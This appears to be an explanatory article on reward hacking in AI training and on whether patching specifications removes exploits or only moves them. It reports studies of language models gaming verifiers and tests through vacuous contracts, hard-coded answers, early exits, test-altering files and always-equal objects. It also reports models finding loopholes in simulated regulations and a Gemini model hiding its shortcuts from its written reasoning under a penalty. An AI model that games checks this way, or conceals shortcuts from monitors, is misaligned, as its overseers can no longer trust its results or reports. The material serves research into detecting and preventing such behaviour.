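### Wrong answers that must fail

Mutation testing can catch this kind of defect. Engineers deliberately add errors to a correct program and check that the tests reject each faulty version, or mutant. A test suite that accepts a mutant is too weak. Before any training on the version task, a designer could have submitted a script that always reports success and seen it earn full reward.

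In the shop example, one mutant takes a flat 10 off a member's bill instead of 10%. It passes both tests, because 10% of 100 is 10. Adding the test price(200, member = true) = 180 makes the mutant fail.

The choice of inputs can also make a test vacuous. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If every test input is negative, a program that returns only zeros passes. They also examined KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors on random inputs. Its inputs varied in their numbers but not in the data's shape or memory layout, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

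### Requirements that nothing can meet

A designer can detect a contradictory precondition by requiring a solver to find one input that satisfies it. *Specification Synthesis with Constrained Horn Clauses* (Prabhu, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that builds in this requirement when it writes specifications for functions whose code is missing. In the paper's example, a program starts with x = 19, adds the output of f to x any number of times, sets y to the output of g, and asserts that y is at least x. An existing solver returned a specification under which f and g have no possible outputs, so the assertion can't fail because no run reaches it.

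Their tool requires the "if" part of every condition to be satisfiable. For the example, it finds that f must return at most 0 and g at least 19. Satisfiability alone would also allow the narrower "f returns −1 and g returns 19", so the tool looks for the most permissive specification that works. It found one for 54 of 65 benchmark problems. The same framework succeeded on 21 problems with one off-the-shelf solver in place of the new algorithm, and on 5 with another.

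An entire task can also be impossible if its tests contradict its description, so that a model can earn reward only by ignoring the description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) checks for such conflicts before an agent starts work. One language-model agent translates the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and a proof checker determines whether any program could satisfy both.

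On SWE-bench tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the method detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and proved up to 51.1%. The table compares it with a language model's judgment alone. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting task wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Conflicting task left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| Sound task wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

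The proofs are only as reliable as the translations, and a manual audit judged 52 of 60 translations faithful. Clearing a task also doesn't mean that its tests are strong, since a test that passes on unchanged code is still consistent with the description.

### What a model learns from weak contracts

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model to write Dafny programs for given contracts. The model earned most of its reward when the verifier accepted the program. Its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

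Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks. In one, about packing cowbells into boxes, the only postcondition was that the result be at least 0, and the model wrote "result := 0". In another, the contract contained a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from answers like these.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in a larger collection for how faithfully each contract matched its description, how much of the solution it gave away and how hard the task was. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, but only 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first run. A new training run on the filtered tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the second run used more sources and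 a different answer format. But the drop suggests that 0.581 was a poor measure of the model's ability to write verified programs.

### Rewarding strong specifications

Other researchers give the model a finished program and train it to write the contract. This makes vacuity easier to exploit, because the model controls the requirement it has to meet. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) found that a model rewarded only for passing the verifier wrote postconditions such as `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`. *LASA* lists eleven earlier methods that use language models for similar work on hardware, none of which checked for vacuity.

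Yan and colleagues added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Two implications must hold:

1. reference precondition → model's precondition
2. reference precondition → (model's postcondition → reference postcondition)

The first implication rules out a contradictory precondition if some input meets the reference precondition, and the second rules out an empty postcondition if the reference postcondition isn't empty. These checks against the reference only block contracts that are too weak, so an impossible postcondition, such as "ensures false", would satisfy the second implication. The verifier would reject that contract because it is too strong for the program to meet.

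They tested the models on 512 held-out programs. "Strong" means at least as strong as the reference:

| Training | Smallest model (0.5B): accepted | Smallest model: strong | Largest model (14B): accepted | Largest model: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 18.0% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Verifier reward only | 92.8% | 20.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| With the strength reward | 65.8% | 30.1% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

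With the verifier reward alone, the largest model's acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points, but its share of strong contracts rose by only 3 points. Training with the strength reward produced many more useful contracts, but with a somewhat lower acceptance rate.

A reference is limited because the reward stops increasing once the model matches it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses mutation testing instead. It runs the program on some inputs, replaces the outputs with wrong ones, and rewards the model for the share of wrong outputs that its contract rejects.

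Suppose a method returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty, and a model's contract for the method is scored by the fraction of wrong outputs it rejects. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the right output is 5, and the wrong outputs tested are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty list, the wrong output tested is 99. A contract that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3, so it scores 1/4. Requiring the result to be in the list as well raises the score to 3/4. To reject the 99 too, the model has to specify the result for the empty list.

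Huang and colleagues compared the two rewards on 232 programs held out from training. With eight attempts per program, their 7B model's contracts rejected 27.0% of the wrong outputs, compared with 20.0% with the reference-based reward and 21.4% before reinforcement learning. The verifier accepted at least one contract for only 16.8% of the programs with their model, 14.2% with the reference-based reward and 11.2% before reinforcement learning.

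In one case, a method searched a list for an item, and the reference contract restricted only the answer "found". That contract rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The reference-based reward gave full credit to a contract that also handled a match in the first position and rejected five. The mutation-based reward kept rising until the model's contract covered every position and rejected all eight.

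Rejecting wrong outputs isn't enough, since a contract that no program can satisfy rejects every output. When Huang and colleagues stopped requiring the verifier to accept the contracts, a smaller model's rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the verifier accepted fewer of its contracts than before reinforcement learning.

They also give zero reward for phrases such as "ensures true" and "requires false". Otherwise, an empty contract that passes the verifier would receive 0.5 out of 1, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification would receive 0.2. A filter that matched only those phrases would still give 0.5 for the always-true condition "500 <= 5000".

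### Tailored solutions and misread tasks

A model can pass every test it sees without learning the general rule. In the shop example, it could return 90 for a member's bill of 100, 180 for a bill of 200, and the full amount otherwise. The do-nothing agent still scores zero, the tests still fail first, and the flat-discount mutant still fails. Only a test with a different amount, preferably one the model hasn't seen, would reveal the problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar failure on reasoning tasks, where models passed the check while avoiding the intended reasoning.

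In larger projects, a model can miss the goal in less obvious ways. *SpecBench* (2026) studies agents that build software of 1,500 to 110,000 lines and traces their reward hacking to features they build in isolation, rather than to tampering with tests.

Strength rewards have a different weakness, in that they can miss bugs in the program itself. In Huang and colleagues' method, an output counts as wrong only if it differs from the program's. If the shop's function mistakenly took 20% off, the strongest contract would require 20% off, and a contract requiring the correct 10% would fail verification.

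*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from a description in English. Before the model writes anything, it fixes a set of test cases with right and wrong outputs, and the specification has to accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. Language models also judge whether the specification captures the problem. After training, the 27B model produced an acceptable specification within four attempts for 84.3% of 300 held-out problems, up from 14.3%. The test cases and judges used for this score are of the same kind as those in the training reward, so the score could miss errors that the reward also misses.

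Some errors still get past these checks. Wang and colleagues used the same kinds of checks to generate reference specifications for the 300 problems. Each specification has two versions, one that states the requirement and one that a computer can run on test cases, and a proof that the two agree. When people reviewed all 300 problems against their descriptions, they found mistakes in 21. In nine of these, both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so the proof was valid but the specification described the wrong task.

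## Does patching a specification only move the exploit?

Requiring a leak stopped the maintenance robot from waiting but made loosening the valve the best policy. Many other fixes also block one useless behaviour and reward another. Whether a patch removes an exploit or only moves it depends on the kind of change the designer makes and what else the agent can do.

### What a stronger formula guarantees

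If a designer patches a specification φ by adding a requirement ψ, every trace that satisfies φ ∧ ψ also satisfies φ. The patch therefore creates no new way to satisfy the specification, and each policy's probability of satisfying it falls or stays the same.

But training responds to how policies rank, and a patch can change the ranking by lowering the top scores. The patch fails if an unintended policy then scores at least as high as the intended one. F leak failed because it left the score for loosening the valve unchanged but pushed the scores for waiting and inspecting below it.

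F inspect ruled out waiting without changing the score for inspecting. If every patch leaves the intended policy's score unchanged, an unintended policy that falls below that score stays below it. There may still be many exploits to exclude. A robot with four possible actions has about a trillion action sequences in a 20-step episode, although a single patch can rule out billions of them.

Patches that change the reward have no such guarantee, because they can rank a failing policy above a passing one. For example, a large enough step penalty made driving off the ledge score higher than inspecting, and discounting gave a high score to a robot that entered a forbidden area late. After changing the reward, a designer therefore has to check policies that used to fail as well as those that used to pass.

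### What each patch may favour next

| Patch | Behaviour it excludes | Behaviour it may favour next | Holds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require an inspection | Waiting | Glancing at a pipe, or checking the one least likely to leak | The label needs a real reading and the formula names the pipes |
| Add a deadline for repairs | Late repairs | Not looking for leaks | The agent can meet the deadline and can't avoid the trigger |
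| Require three inspections | Inspecting only once | Inspecting the same pipe three times | Each pipe has its own label |
| Change "between" to "after … until" | Leaving the door open to escape the rule | Never opening the door | The agent can't avoid the opening, or the formula requires it |
| Charge for every step | Slow completion | Ending the episode early, or rushing | Only finishing the task ends the episode, and the charge is small |
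| Penalise idleness | Standing still | Driving in circles | Only useful work counts as activity |
| Require a leak | Waiting | Causing a leak | The agent can't cause one, or loses more than it gains by doing so |
| Ban loosening the valve | Loosening the valve | Cracking a joint | The bans cover every way of causing a leak |
| Inject leaks during training | Ignoring leaks | Responding only to signs of an injected leak | The agent can't tell injected leaks from real ones |
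| Set a minimum witness probability | Always waiting | Causing just enough leaks | Only leaks outside the agent's control count |
| Add a test that fails on the old code | Leaving the code unchanged | Hard-coding the tested answers | Hidden tests use other inputs |

The penalties for each step and for idleness change the reward, and injecting leaks changes the training environment. The other patches only remove ways to succeed.

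Dharna and colleagues recommend revising the reward when the scoring rule is at fault, and fixing bugs or adding constraints when the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. They add that the boundary between these cases is fuzzy. With the valve, for example, the designer can either ban loosening in the formula or fit a lock, which works even if no sensor can tell when the robot touches the valve.

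### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known theoretical result on this question. It compares a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. The pair is hackable if the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. If no such policies exist, raising the proxy score can never lower the true score.

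They prove that when the agent can choose any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This result excludes rewards that score every policy the same.

Random mixtures are what make the standard so demanding. Suppose the robot looks after two pipes, and the true reward is the share of leaks it finds:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
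| Inspect neither pipe | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect one pipe | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Inspect both pipes | 1 | 1 |
| Inspect both with probability 0.7, otherwise neither | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly, but it ranks inspecting one pipe above the random mixture, while the true reward ranks the mixture higher. The same problem arises for any proxy value for "one pipe" other than 0.5, because some mixture has a value between that number and 0.5.

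Even so, the best policy under this proxy is to inspect both pipes, which is what the designer wants. The theorem concerns every pair of policies, while a designer mainly needs the policy at the end of training to be good. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. But they don't assume that training finds the best policy, and an agent that got stuck inspecting one pipe would look 90% successful.

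The results still hold if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still include every small adjustment to the action probabilities, which is enough for the proof. The results assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A temporal formula can meet these assumptions if the state also includes the automaton's state and the time step.

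For a finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as the policies don't all visit the same states and take the same actions equally often. The designer's own proxy may still be hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

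Small changes in what the owner values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly scores cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5 in total) above cleaning only the last.

A designer with a short list of policies can check every pair, as in the tables for the leak robot. The theorem guarantees nothing about a policy that isn't on the list. After F leak was added to the specification, a designer who had compared only waiting and inspecting would have expected the robot to inspect.

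*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a less strict standard, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human behaviour. F leak can fail even this standard if the base policy is a robot that waits, because loosening the valve immediately is optimal and leaves more leaks.

### Patches depend on detectors

The strengthening argument is about labels, each of which is computed by a detector. A patch that uses a new label therefore relies on a new detector, which the agent may be able to fool. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the model that assigned its reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a gridworld in which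 an agent has to water tomatoes, but visiting a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. An agent trained on what it sees never waters all of them.

The formula determines which false readings benefit the agent. Under G(leak → F fix), the robot benefits if the leak detector misses a leak or the repair detector fires without a repair, so it could satisfy the formula by covering the leak sensor. Adding F inspect means the robot also benefits if the inspection detector fires without an inspection.

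Adding a detector to a conjunction doesn't make cheating easier, because the agent still has to satisfy all the old requirements. But the patch may exclude less than the designer thinks. If a glance at a pipe makes inspect true, then in an episode with sound pipes a glance and a real inspection can produce the same trace, so no formula over these labels can distinguish them. The designer then needs a better detector or a new label.

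Each new detector can also make mistakes. If a detector for loosening the valve gave a false alarm in 10% of episodes, banning loosening would cut the inspecting robot's score from 0.97 to about 0.87. A policy that avoided the valve and nearby pipes might then score higher than inspecting, the intended policy.

Penalising the evidence of a behaviour can make the behaviour harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, during a training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Hacking-related wording fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run outside production and that solution features associated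 with reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a drop of about 10%, much smaller than the 61% drop in wording.

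This is an analogy for temporal patches rather than a test of them, because Google didn't tighten a formula and retrain the model on it. The shortcuts themselves presumably kept earning reward. The equivalent for the maintenance robot would be penalizing it for writing "loosened the valve" in its log.

### Experiments that patch and retrain

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward. The model had three ways to pass without solving the problem: returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting the program before the tests ran, or adding a file that changes how the tests work. An answer counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the training tests but less than 10% of a complete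 set.

After about 180 training steps, when 40% of answers were hacks, they copied the model and continued training under different rewards. Three of the copies had two exploits blocked and one left open:

| Exploit left open | Share of answers using it, 60 steps later |
|---|---|
| Object that equals anything | 61% |
| File that changes the tests | 54% |
| Early exit | 49% |

The open exploit accounted for 85–91% of the hacks in each copy, so the total hack rate was somewhere between 54% and 72%. Without any patches, the rate levelled off near 65%. Blocking two of the three exploits therefore changed which exploit the model used much more than it changed how often the model cheated.

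This design guarantees that an exploit remains, so it can't show whether a complete set of patches would prevent exploits. When another copy trained on the complete tests, its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. This drop follows partly from the definition of a hack, because an answer counts as one only if it fails almost all of the complete tests, and such answers now earned almost no reward. An exploit that also passed the complete tests would not have been counted.

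Training on the complete tests didn't remove the model's ability to hack. Beigi and colleagues showed the model known hacks and measured how often it could judge the answer, predict that the tests would accept it and explain why. It did all three about 74% of the time when they copied the model and 71% at the end of training on the complete tests. When they switched a copy back to the original reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% of answers in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A designer who loosens a specification after a successful patch may therefore see the old exploit return quickly.

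In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeated patching worked well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a flawed reward, train an agent on it, and collect preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy. They use these preferences to learn a correction to the reward, then train again. Their method mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that the original reward overvalued, and leaves other rewards unchanged where possible.

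Tests of the repair method covered the tomato gridworld and simulations of traffic control, insulin treatment and pandemic restrictions. In the traffic task, the original reward was average speed, and the trained vehicles blocked a motorway ramp so that others couldn't join. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments. Further training on the repaired reward gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance on the insulin task eventually got worse.

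The preferences in these experiments came from the true reward, with some random noise, so they usually exposed any exploit that appeared in the comparisons. Designers often lack preferences this reliable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if a round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and comparisons between all the relevant pairs of runs. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop changing, and it establishes unhackability only between the trained policy and the reference policy.

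Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) patch the reward during training in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their agent is a language model, and its reward comes from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. Every five steps, a third model checks 32 responses for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage, and can add one penalty. The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

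Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story in a separate creative-writing run contained the word "galactic". The table shows scores on outside benchmarks:

| Task | Reward | Best score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Preference model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
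| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best score and reduced the later decline by more than half, but didn't eliminate it. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones persisted at low rates, so the list of active penalties tended to grow. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the preference model on the habits they had found, but this didn't prevent reward hacking either.

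### A hundred rounds of patches

The strongest evidence that each patch only leads to another exploit comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained language models to earn points in simulations of regulated activities, such as buying airline tickets. The model writes a plan, and a simulator run by another language model scores the outcome. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against that loophole, and later plans that break the rule earn nothing.

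The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the simulations. The models kept finding loopholes until the end, even though each new rule could only shrink the set of allowed plans. Many rules addressed a plan's wording but not the underlying trick, so some later plans reused the trick in wording that complied with the rule.

Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 made the models take longer to find their first loophole, but they still found most of the loopholes that real regulators had later closed. Making the model's outputs less random reduced the share of these loopholes it found from 70% to 57% in three of the simulations, probably because it explored less.

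The count of loopholes overstates how badly patching failed. Most simulations reached their highest scores early, so later loopholes added to the count without beating the best early scores. The reward also included a bonus for beating the previous best score, which encouraged the model to keep searching. Finally, a language model judged which plans matched known loopholes. It agreed with human judgments on 93 of 100 pairs, but Liu and colleagues warn that it can miss legal subtleties.

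Human institutions have had similar difficulty. In the US, Congress limited one way of delaying generic drugs in 2003, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that payments to delay generics could be challenged under antitrust law. Bills against other delaying tactics were still pending in 2026. In a simulation of the US rules on generic drugs, the model found these loopholes in roughly the same order.

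### Bounded tasks and open environments

Engineers can reasonably treat patching as ordinary debugging when the agent has few options and someone can check the result. For the maintenance robot, the designer can calculate the score of each known policy, add F inspect, require a proper gauge reading, and check whether inspection is now the highest-scoring policy. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) takes this approach in an environment with 103 programming problems, patching all known vulnerabilities and using the patched environment to train models that don't cheat, as a comparison group.

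But the word "known" matters here, because a stronger agent may find exploits that a weaker one missed. Beigi and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same flawed tests. The hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. A designer who tested the reward only on the smallest model might have thought it needed little repair.

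More capable models don't always cheat more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better-patched training environments could be part of the reason, but companies change many other things between models.

The two positions disagree mainly about what the designer can observe. Training on complete tests nearly eliminated the hacks that Beigi and colleagues could measure, and the repairs by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked with a judge that had access to the true reward. In both cases, an independent measure of success guided the patches. When the specification is the only measure, a designer can't tell whether a patch removed an exploit or only hid it from the detectors.

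The number of remaining exploits matters less than how the best one scores against the intended policy. If the best exploit scores 0.95 and the intended policy scores 0.97, the objective favors the intended policy, however many lower-scoring exploits exist. But a detector that wrongly flags 3% of honest episodes would be enough to reverse that 0.02 gap.
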